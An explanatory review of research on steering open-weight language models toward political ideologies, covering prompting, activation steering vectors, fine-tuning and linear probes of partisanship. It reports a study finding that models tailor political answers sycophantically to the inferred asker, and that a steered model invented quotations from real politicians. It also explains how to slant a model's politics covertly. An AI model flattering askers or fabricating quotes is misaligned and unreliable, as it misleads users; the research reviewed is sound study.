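# Steering open-weight language models toward political and extremist identities, and what governance can do about it

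## What does it mean to steer an open-weight model toward an ideology?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Most people use such a model through a hosted service like ChatGPT, whose operator keeps the weights on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Steering such a model toward an ideology means changing the model, or the way it runs, so that its text about politics leans toward a chosen side, whether left, right or a more extreme movement.

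Users of a hosted chatbot control only the text they enter. The operator chooses the model version, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation (the system prompt) and any web search behind the interface, and can change all of them without notice. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, queried five chatbot configurations daily for 30 days in September and October 2026. Three times, a service changed in a way that shifted its political judgments but left little or no trace on the screen.

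By contrast, someone who holds a model's weight file can keep that version unchanged for as long as they like. They can read and overwrite any intermediate number the model computes. They can also retrain the model and publish the result under a new name, as some people have already done for political ends. The only developer safeguards that come with the file are behaviors trained into the weights, and the holder can change those too.

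Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024 with about eight billion parameters, shows what there is to overwrite. The software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. That list then passes through 32 layers. Each layer reads the list, computes a correction from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the correction on:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + correction

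The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, a number that someone adds at a middle layer remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

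### Prompts, runtime edits and weight edits

The simplest way to change a model's politics is to ask it to take on a political identity in the prompt. *Political Plasticity* (2026) used system prompts that tell the model to answer as a person with a left or a right ideology. Such prompts have a large effect on larger models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire that scores respondents from -10 (left) to +10 (right) on economics, with a second scale from libertarian to authoritarian. With its weights unchanged, Gemma 3 12B scored -2.73 on economics with no instructions, +6.94 when playing a laissez-faire capitalist and -7.42 when playing a Marxist, a range that covers most of the scale.

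Prompting does not always work, though. The smallest model in that study, Gemma 3 1B, answered at chance level whatever role it was given. Almost every model also failed to play the authoritarian left. Their economic answers moved left as requested, but on social questions they chose the authoritarian side at or slightly below the chance rate. The models were not refusing, since a search for refusal phrases found almost none.

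A runtime edit changes the model's activations instead of the text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) breaks the usual method into three steps: pick a concept, compute a steering vector that captures it, and add that vector to the model's activations at chosen layers while it generates text. A common way to compute the vector is to run the model on contrasting pairs of texts and average the differences between their activations. If h is an activation and v the steering vector, the software replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A vector that points from left-leaning toward right-leaning text should push the output right when α is positive and left when it is negative, so the same vector can in principle be used to steer in either direction. A related edit, ablation, removes the part of h that lies along v.

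A weight edit changes the model file itself. The standard method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on that its maker can distribute separately or merge into the weights. Someone can also skip training and directly alter the matrices through which layers write to the residual stream, which makes something like a runtime edit permanent.

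| | Prompt | Runtime edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | Activations, during generation | The parameters |
| Access needed | A text box | The weights and control of the software that runs them | The weights, or a provider that sells fine-tuning |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Some example texts and a few runs of the model; no training | From modest (LoRA) to heavy (full fine-tuning of a large model) |
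| What it leaves behind | Nothing once the prompt is gone | An untouched weight file; the vector sits in the software | A different file, and every copy carries the change |

Ostermann and colleagues rate these methods using other researchers' results, and they call the ratings indicative. In their assessment, prompting takes few resources but is sensitive to wording. Full fine-tuning is dependable on its target, but it needs a lot of computing and data, can damage unrelated abilities and is hard to undo. Runtime steering is comparatively precise, and whoever runs the model can switch it off instantly. However, a model often uses the same numbers to represent several concepts, so changing one can change another. They add that runtime steering complicates attribution and accountability, which matters here because two people can run byte-identical copies of a model and get different political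 views from them.

Applying a vector takes little compute, but finding out what it means may take much more, which the cost row doesn't show. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a study of partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, required sustained supercomputer time, mostly to break the model's activations into interpretable pieces. Someone who only wants slanted output can skip that work.

### What counts as an ideological identity

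Making a model "conservative" or "progressive" can mean at least three things. The first is giving it positions on single issues, such as support for or opposition to a carbon tax or tighter borders. The second is identification with a party or movement, so that the model writes as a member would. Before its instruction training, for example, Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person plural, and one about the conservative Heritage Foundation in that organisation's voice. The third is the use of words and frames that mark a text as coming from one camp, even when the text doesn't argue for a position.

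A model can take distinctive positions on some issues without being measurably closer to one party overall. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 148,000 writing tasks in Swedish on issues in Sweden's 2026 election, and scored each model's stance from -2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it). When the prompt took no side, xAI's Grok 4.3 differed sharply from the other five on some issues. It scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where the others averaged about zero, and -0.5 on a third legal gender, where they averaged +0.8. Yet across 97 issues, Grok was equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, and no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically reliable margin.

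A model's lean on one issue does not predict its lean on another. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), both Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward urgency on climate and toward Ukraine in its war with Russia, but stayed near neutral on immigration. The lean also varied with the task. Grok would help write a text that played down the climate problem, but gave no such view when asked for an opinion.

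The style of a text can become more partisan while the facts it reports stay the same. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares two encyclopedia sentences about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signing a ban on abortion once cardiac activity is detectable. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally. Grokipedia, which xAI's language model writes, reports the same signing but opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". An automatic classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for the Wikipedia sentence and 0.9999996 for the Grokipedia sentence. Calling DeWine "a longstanding opponent of abortion rights" would presumably slant the sentence the other way without changing the event it reports.

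Writing style can also distort measures of partisanship. Tam trained one such measure on tweets by members of Congress and found that a single internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, shifted the scores of nearly all texts slightly toward the Republican end. The tweets that activated this feature most strongly shared a format, with numbered points, cited statistics and the tone of an official inquiry, but had no policy in common. Republicans had used that format more often in this set of tweets, so a model can score as slightly Republican because it writes formally. An edit that changes such a score may therefore have changed the model's style more than its politics.

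### Measuring a model's politics

Researchers measure political lean in two main ways. A forced-choice test makes the model agree or disagree with fixed statements. The Political Compass Test has 62 of these, and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) quotes a typical one, "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The model must pick one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no option for "it depends". An open-ended test has the model write text and then scores it. Tam's prompts were unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Llama 3.1 8B Instruct completed that one by calling the topic complex and sensitive, then listing arguments for and against.

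Language models, including open-weight ones, usually lean left on forced-choice tests. The larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models tested by Debevc and colleagues scored mostly in the libertarian-left quadrant of the political compass. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire. The study found that all of them clustered to the left of the average member of parliament, with no difference between open and closed models or between Chinese and Western ones.

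Tam did not find the left lean reported in earlier studies when the model wrote free text. Across 84 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote balanced text on every political topic. Tam attributes the difference to forced-choice tests, which don't allow balanced answers. A model that would otherwise set out both sides has to pick one, and the answers it defaults to happen to be ones the test codes as progressive. The lean in earlier studies may therefore be partly a product of the test format.

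This argument has merit, because the format does produce spurious scores. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which always picked the first option on the Political Compass, strongly disagree, would score +4.36 toward authoritarian regardless of what the statements said. They also warn against reading a score near the centre as moderation, since random answers produce the same result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that language models may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The questioner's identity could also matter. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) puts the same questions to models with and without an opening line in which the asker claims to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican, and concludes that such audits capture sycophancy toward whoever the model infers is asking.

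But format cannot fully explain the lean. When Debevc and colleagues let models write out an answer before choosing an option, scores moved further left, by about 0.7 points on each axis in ordinary chat and by more when the model reasoned at length first. That comparison rests on only twelve matching prompt set-ups per model, and the shift in ordinary chat could be noise, but the lean remained when models wrote first and then had to choose. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a survey in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' written answers.

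The most direct test of written answers from recent models comes from the Washington Post. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen political questions, allowed 30 words for each answer, and scored by hand whether the answer held left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with left-leaning arguments only:

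| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya model on conservative principles.

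Thirty words leave little room for balance, and Anthropic objected that its model usually has more space for context. The Swedish study, which let models write several hundred words, lends this objection some support. OpenAI's model, the most one-sided in the Post's test, was the most balanced of the six in the Swedish study. Most of its texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of 107 issues, compared with 9 for Grok. The two studies differ in language, questions and model version, so length may not be the only cause. A language model scored the Swedish texts, and the planned check by human coders was not yet complete. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI dismisses multiple-choice tests as a narrow slice of everyday use and estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any sign of political bias, as the company defines it.

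Role-play gives another measure of political lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) took eight models through scenarios of mounting pressure, such as a dispute over a union at work, and had other models grade the values they displayed from -100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven scored between +25 and +39, while Grok scored -8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the graders gave a deliberately balanced control text about +15, so some of the apparent lean may come from the graders.

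Models' apparent politics differ at least as much between abstract and concrete questions as between choosing an answer and writing one. Barmettler also gave flagship models the official booklets for 48 real Swiss referenda and asked for a yes or no vote on each, again a forced choice. The left lean disappeared, and most of the eight models in the main analysis agreed best with the parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

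The lean returns when chatbots are asked about named governments. Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from -5 to +5 for their long-run effect on the country. All five gave positive average scores to the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to both Trump administrations. The prompt asked for empirical judgment, not political preference, but Vasilyev does not try to say which the scores reflect.

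An unaltered model has no single political position against which to measure an edit. It scores differently on the Political Compass, in short answers and in essays, and adding a steering vector or retraining the weights may not change these scores in the same way. A study can instead give the original and edited models the same test, with the same wording, and compare the results. This is straightforward with an open-weight model because researchers can still run the original.

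## Do language models represent political ideology as a direction?

Steering with a vector assumes that left-leaning and right-leaning text differ in some consistent way inside the model. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a model that predicts a label from a language model's activations. They give the language model labeled inputs, such as the names of politicians with known voting records, and save the activations. They then find the weighted sum of the activation values that best predicts the labels, and test it on inputs they held back. The weights form a vector with one entry for each activation value, so they define a direction. The further an activation lies along that direction, the higher the probe's score.

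A probe's success is strong evidence of how a model represents ideology only if the probe is simple. A large neural network trained on the same activations might itself compute a text's politics. A weighted sum is too simple to do this, so if it predicts well on new inputs, the activations must already arrange the information roughly along a line.

### Probing with the names of politicians

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three open-weight chat models with seven billion parameters each. Vicuna is Llama 2 with further training, so the three are not fully independent. The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists estimate from lawmakers' votes, so that lawmakers who vote together get similar scores. The scores run from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

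The sample was the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), a total of 552 people counting non-voting delegates, mid-term replacements and the president. For each politician, the prompt asked for a statement by that person and started the answer with "In 2019 [name] said that". The researchers recorded the model's activations at that point, before it had written any of the statement.

They took these activations from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each model has 32 layers with 32 heads apiece, so each needed 1,024 separate probes. For every head, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which finds the weights θ that minimise

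L(θ) = Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the head's activation for lawmaker i, yᵢ is that lawmaker's score, and θ·xᵢ is the probe's prediction. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ, which they set to 1, controls how heavily. Without the penalty, a probe with over a hundred weights and only 276 lawmakers to learn from could fit chance patterns in the sample.

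They fitted each probe on half the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by the rank correlation between predicted and real scores, which is 1 if lawmakers are in the same order on both and about 0 if the scores are unrelated.

| Rank correlation | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
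| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best linear probe, scores shuffled | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| 32 best linear probes, averaged | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| The same 32 probes on news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, did no better overall than the linear ones. This suggests that most of the information the heads carry about these scores is linear. To test whether 1,024 probes could fit any set of labels, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among lawmakers, and the best probes reached only about 0.15. They also replaced each score with a wavy function of itself, which keeps a systematic link to the lawmaker but destroys the left–right order. The best probes then reached about 0.55, so they do not fit every systematic label equally well.

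A model might have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are probably in its training data. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 US news outlets. They compared the results with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels of analysts rate articles. The correlations were 0.72 to 0.80, so the direction isn't specific to Congress. But a model can associate an outlet's name with its political reputation, as it can with a politician's, so the test doesn't show that the probes recognise an ideological argument. The researchers also ran the probes word by word over essays the models wrote. Passages on the benefits of immigration scored as liberal and passages on its problems as conservative, but the researchers present these as examples and leave a systematic test to later work.

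DW-NOMINATE scores in a polarised Congress are also closely tied to party, so a probe could predict them fairly well from party alone. If the parties are equal in size and their scores do not overlap, which is roughly true of the 116th Congress, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.85, it would also need a rank correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The best probes therefore seem to capture some differences within each party, but party alone could account for most of their success.

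Much of the signal also comes from the politician's name, regardless of the task. In a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) reproduced the Llama 2 result and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Nourji then asked the models only to spell the same politicians' names backwards. Probes trained on activations from this task still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the prompts that asked for a statement.

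### Probing with politicians' own words

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, avoided relying on names by using 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted from September 2016 to February 2023. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saved the residual stream at the last token in every layer, and trained probes to predict whether the author was a Republican or a Democrat. The probes were logistic regressions, the usual linear probe for a label with two values.

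Tam reports the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off between the parties.

In the first five layers, AUC ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.70. It rose through the next nine layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and then rose slowly to about 0.945 by the end. At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, the learned direction separated the tweets with an AUC of 0.945. Cross-validation, which tests a probe only on tweets left out of its training, gave 0.935, a better estimate of how the probe would do on new tweets.

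Even that figure may be too high for tweets by new authors. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, but doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets in the same part. With well over a hundred tweets per member on average, a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and the test data. A probe could then learn one senator's slogans, hashtags or home state, link them to a party, and use them to classify that senator's tweets in the test data. The size of this effect is unknown. A stricter test would hold out all tweets by some authors, which is possible because the dataset records each tweet's account. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because each lawmaker contributed one prompt and so fell in only one half.

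When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes far more about partisanship than its answers show. But some of the gap between the probe and the model's answers has other causes. Many tweets have no political content, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", and Tam notes that these lower accuracy more than AUC. The probe was also trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without training on the task.

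How well a direction separates the parties depends heavily on the method used to find it. At layer 18, the difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations, a common choice of steering vector, had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's AUC of 0.935 or more as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the gap alone doesn't show that, because the probe also reads a single direction. Activations may vary along the difference of means for reasons unrelated to party, such as a tweet's topic or length, and training can adjust the probe's direction to cancel some of that variation.

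### One axis or several?

A probe trained on one left–right score returns one left–right direction, even if the model contains several. Political science has the same problem. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of political divisions on the social network X, cites earlier work on parliamentary votes which found that the number of dimensions varies between legislatures and periods. When parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split, so a single dimension fits well even if lawmakers disagree about several separate issues.

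Tam's second method gives better evidence that the partisan direction is more like a sum of talking points than a single idea of left and right. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into features that are meant to be interpretable. Tam's version had 32,768 features, with at most 64 active for any tweet. At layer 18, those features predicted party with an AUC of 0.911, slightly below the 0.935 from the full activation. Of the ten features with the most weight, five had a recognisable political theme. One was activated by attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Republicans. Another was activated by talk of voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all by Democrats. The other five were harder to interpret, including one for heated rhetoric that both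 parties' tweets activated about equally.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, set out to separate the parts from the start. They defined four dimensions, each with a left and a right pole:

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
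| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about them from both poles of the relevant dimension. They looked for a separate direction for each dimension in eight Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with one to eight billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the results depended heavily on the layer. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, which they code as left, had a similarity of 0.85 to the direction for civil authority, which they code as right. At layer 28, the similarity was -0.17. A direction taken from an early layer could therefore mix views that people would put on opposite sides.

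Both figures came from the method that classified statements least accurately, so the 0.85 may partly reflect something other than politics. Comparing the probes' accuracy gives more persuasive evidence. A probe trained on a single left–right axis did about as well as the four specialised probes on statements like those in its training data, but it did worse on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias questionnaire, where the specialised probes stayed accurate.

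The four dimensions are debatable. The civil dimension includes guns, and this scheme would count favouring individual liberty on guns as left, though in American politics that position usually belongs to conservatives. GPT-4o also wrote every training statement to match a few keywords, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's version of "market" or "tradition". The study shows that models can tell these themes apart, but not that they sort politics into exactly these four dimensions.

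Other results point to a broad left–right direction that many kinds of text share. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) found that left, centre and right texts about globalisation and the economy fell roughly in that order along one dominant direction. Centre texts also formed a dense band at right angles to it, which the study interprets as uncertainty near the midpoint. A behavioural study, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), found that prompts that pushed models in one political direction shifted their answers on several axes together. This could reflect a shared direction inside the models, or training text that usually presents those positions together.

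In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested whether the direction found by Kim and colleagues plays the same part in different tasks. Changing it altered how models labelled the bias of political statements, but had less effect on whom they said a liberal or conservative would vote for. Zhang infers that models hold several partly separate representations of ideology. A 2026 thesis with the same title extends the work by applying the text-based direction to images, including 550 official portraits of members of Congress. In it, Zhang argues that models link names, party, policy positions and visual style in one dimension. If so, that dimension may track whatever Americans associate with each party, which is broader than ideology.

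The relation between this direction and other concepts also changes with the prompt. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican" and compared their activations for 9,493 common words. For each prompt, they built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis from pairs of opposite words. In Llama 3.1 8B with no such instruction, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal prompt (0.75), while words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" under the conservative prompt (0.79).

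Seven other models changed in much the same way. The differences between the liberal and conservative prompts correlated at 0.84 on average between models. They also resembled the differences between two simple word models that the researchers trained, one on liberal and the other on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. These figures describe how the liberal–conservative axis relates to other axes, not how far the axis itself turns. But they mean that a direction measured under a neutral prompt may carry different associations once the model is playing a role, which could change both the side effects of steering and the readings of a fixed probe.

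The evidence fits a broad left–right direction made up of narrower themes that tend to appear together in American text. The broad direction may be enough to produce generally partisan output, but it would work poorly for producing an unusual mix of views, such as support for both a large welfare state and strict limits on immigration.

### Politics outside the United States

Mixes like that are common in Europe. Hu and colleagues cite France's National Front, which is commonly called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. Researchers often place European parties on two axes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties on an economic left–right axis and another running from green and libertarian values to traditional and nationalist ones. It uses the models' votes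 on parliamentary motions, not their activations.

Kim and colleagues tried their American probes on 411 parties from other countries, using Llama 2 and left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes party platforms. The overall correlation was 0.53. It was much higher in some English-speaking countries (0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada, 0.85 in the United Kingdom) but weak or even negative in some other countries, so the direction does not measure left and right everywhere.

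This could mean that models lack a left–right direction for other countries, or that they have one that differs from the American one. Nourji tested this by training new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Their left–right scores came from their votes, using a method much like DW-NOMINATE. Because these politicians served long before the models were trained, Nourji also probed the models on members of the three US Congresses from the same years.

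| Rank correlation of the best probe | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Probes scored nearly as well on the older Congresses as on the recent one, so age can't explain the gap. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that their left–right divide may not match the American one exactly. The task is also harder, because a probe has to order several political groups from 15 countries, whereas in Congress it can get most of its score by telling two parties apart.

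Even so, the attention heads that best predicted American ideology were largely the ones that best predicted European ideology. The two rankings of heads had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with each other, but only 0.48 to 0.62 with the ranking from the reversed-name task. This suggests that the models process American and European ideology in largely the same heads. It does not show that they use the same direction for both, because Nourji fitted separate weights for each parliament. A vector built from European examples would probably steer a model on European politics better than one built from American examples.

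### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can find information that doesn't affect what the model writes. Nourji's probes could predict a senator's voting record from activations recorded while the model reversed the letters of the senator's name, a task that requires no knowledge of the senator's politics. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with ideology. Most women in Congress are Democrats, for instance, so a direction that encodes gender would predict party to some extent.

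Only an intervention can show whether these directions influence a model's output. Kim and colleagues and Tam each made runtime edits along the directions they found, and the political slant of the output generally shifted as predicted, so the directions are more than by-products. But a head's predictive power was an unreliable guide to whether steering it would work. In Llama 2, one of the ten most predictive heads was in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84, yet the slant of the text barely changed when Kim and colleagues steered only heads in layers 22 to 32. Steering heads in earlier layers had a clear effect, possibly because the change had more layers in which to build up.

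### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small, older models. The three that Kim and colleagues probed date from 2023, and Tam studied one eight-billion-parameter model from 2024. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 3 separated left-leaning from right-leaning statements more clearly with eight billion parameters than with three billion, but that is weak evidence about models many times larger. Tam warns that larger or newer models may represent partisanship across more layers or in a different way.

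Kozlowski and colleagues studied a much wider range of model sizes, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. All eight models had a liberal–conservative axis whose associations changed with the political role, so such structure is unlikely to be limited to small models. However, they built that axis from pairs of words and did not test it against lawmakers' votes or tweets, so their study does not establish whether the high correlations found in 7B and 8B models also hold at 70B. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models such as ChatGPT, because a probe needs the model's activations, which the companies do not release.

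## How far does an edit change what the model says?

Both basic edits are short calculations on an activation h. Take a direction v of length 1 that points from left-leaning toward right-leaning text. The product h·v, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far h lies along v. The edits are then:

addition: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The length of h is 5 and h·v is 3. Ablation subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which removes the political part and keeps the rest. Adding 20% of the activation's length means setting α to 1, which gives (4, 4). An equal push to the left gives (2, 4), which is still to the right of zero. Crossing zero would take a push of more than 60% of the length, so pushing an activation toward one side does not guarantee that it ends up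 there.

The software repeats the edit as the model generates each token. Studies measure the edit's strength, α, in different units. Tam gives it as a share of the activation's length. Kim and colleagues replace an attention head's activation x with x + ασθ, where θ is the vector of probe weights for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its activations. A strength of 20 in their study is therefore not comparable to 20% in Tam's.

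### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues asked their three models for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and started each answer with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They used seven edit strengths from -30 to 30 and six settings for the number of heads edited, which produced 1,134 essays. GPT-4o rated the slant of each on a seven-point scale. Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) also rated 21 of the Llama 2 essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

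When the researchers edited 64 or more heads, the correlation between the edit's strength and the essay's slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Strength therefore accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in slant in Llama 2 and 15% in the other two (the square of each correlation). The edit shifts the average slant, but its strength is a poor predictor of any single essay's slant. The further training that turned Llama 2 into Vicuna may have weakened the edit's effect.

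The edit worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. Without an edit, Llama 2 wrote an essay describing same-sex marriage as a fundamental human right, and a push to the left (α = -20) barely changed the essay. Pushing left may have a limited effect in general, since all three models leaned liberal without any edit. After a push to the right (α = 20), Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then, in the same essay, that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

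The edit also shifted what Llama 2 wrote about events after its training data ended. The researchers supplied neutral facts about two such events, and the correlations were 0.48 for a 2024 law on nuclear energy and 0.47 for the 2023 strike by US car workers. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 21 essays per event. Llama 2 supported the nuclear law when pushed in either direction, but the left-leaning version stressed climate and disadvantaged communities, while the right-leaning one stressed independence from Russia and China. On the strike, the left-leaning version wrote a paragraph about solidarity and workers' rights, and the right-leaning one wrote a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary.

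Stronger edits make the text less coherent. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of each model's essays as coherent. At -50, Mistral's essay on abortion kept repeating "or are not able to work". In Llama 2, edits confined to the late layers had almost no effect. Their correlation was -0.02, compared with 0.54 for edits to the first 21 layers.

### Reversed stances and invented quotations

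Tam edited the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 18, using 150 prompts on contested subjects and pushes of 15% to 30% of the activation's length. By that layer the partisan direction is stable, and enough layers remain for the change to affect the text. Tam prints these examples, among others:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would... | give every American comprehensive insurance | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
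| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would... | raise earnings for about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
| Bernie Sanders represents... | "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party" | "the radical left" |
| Repealing Obamacare would... | be a "reckless" move | raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be... | a "grave threat" to democracy | "a power grab by Trump", though 13 seats would be constitutional |

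The first two rows show reversed stances. In the third, mostly the tone changes. Both completions place Sanders on the left, but one sounds like a supporter and the other like an opponent. The edit failed in the last two rows. Both completions about Obamacare oppose repeal. On the Supreme Court, the push to the left produced the usual conservative position, and the push to the right produced a muddled answer that ended by defending a larger court.

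Many completions also cited authorities that suited the chosen side. The leftward text on the minimum wage cited the Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank, and the rightward text cited the libertarian Cato Institute. The model also invented quotations from real people. Even under the weakest push to the right, it attributed a warning of a 20–30% tax increase to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman. The leftward text on the Supreme Court attributed the phrase "grave threat" to Barack Obama at a fundraiser. Tam could not trace such statements to anything these people had said. Readers may find a named source more convincing than an unsupported opinion, so this side effect could make slanted text more misleading.

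Pushing the model left or right also changed its answers to some questions that do not mention politics. Asked where in the US to move, it suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. According to Tam, pushing had no such effect on answers about which car to buy or how to power a home.

Tam calls the changes systematic but gives no success rate for the 150 prompts, and acknowledges in the later paper that pushes sometimes had the opposite effect. The examples also have no unedited completions beside them, so it is hard to tell how much each edit changed. The examples show that an edit can make the model reverse a stance and fabricate support for the new one, but they don't show how often this happens.

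### Steering toward the centre

Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. After ablation, the model answered Tam's prompt about Sanders with a plain description of the senator's job. But it still gave a conservative answer about Medicare for All, calling it "a step back for patient care", and still warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what the edit removed.

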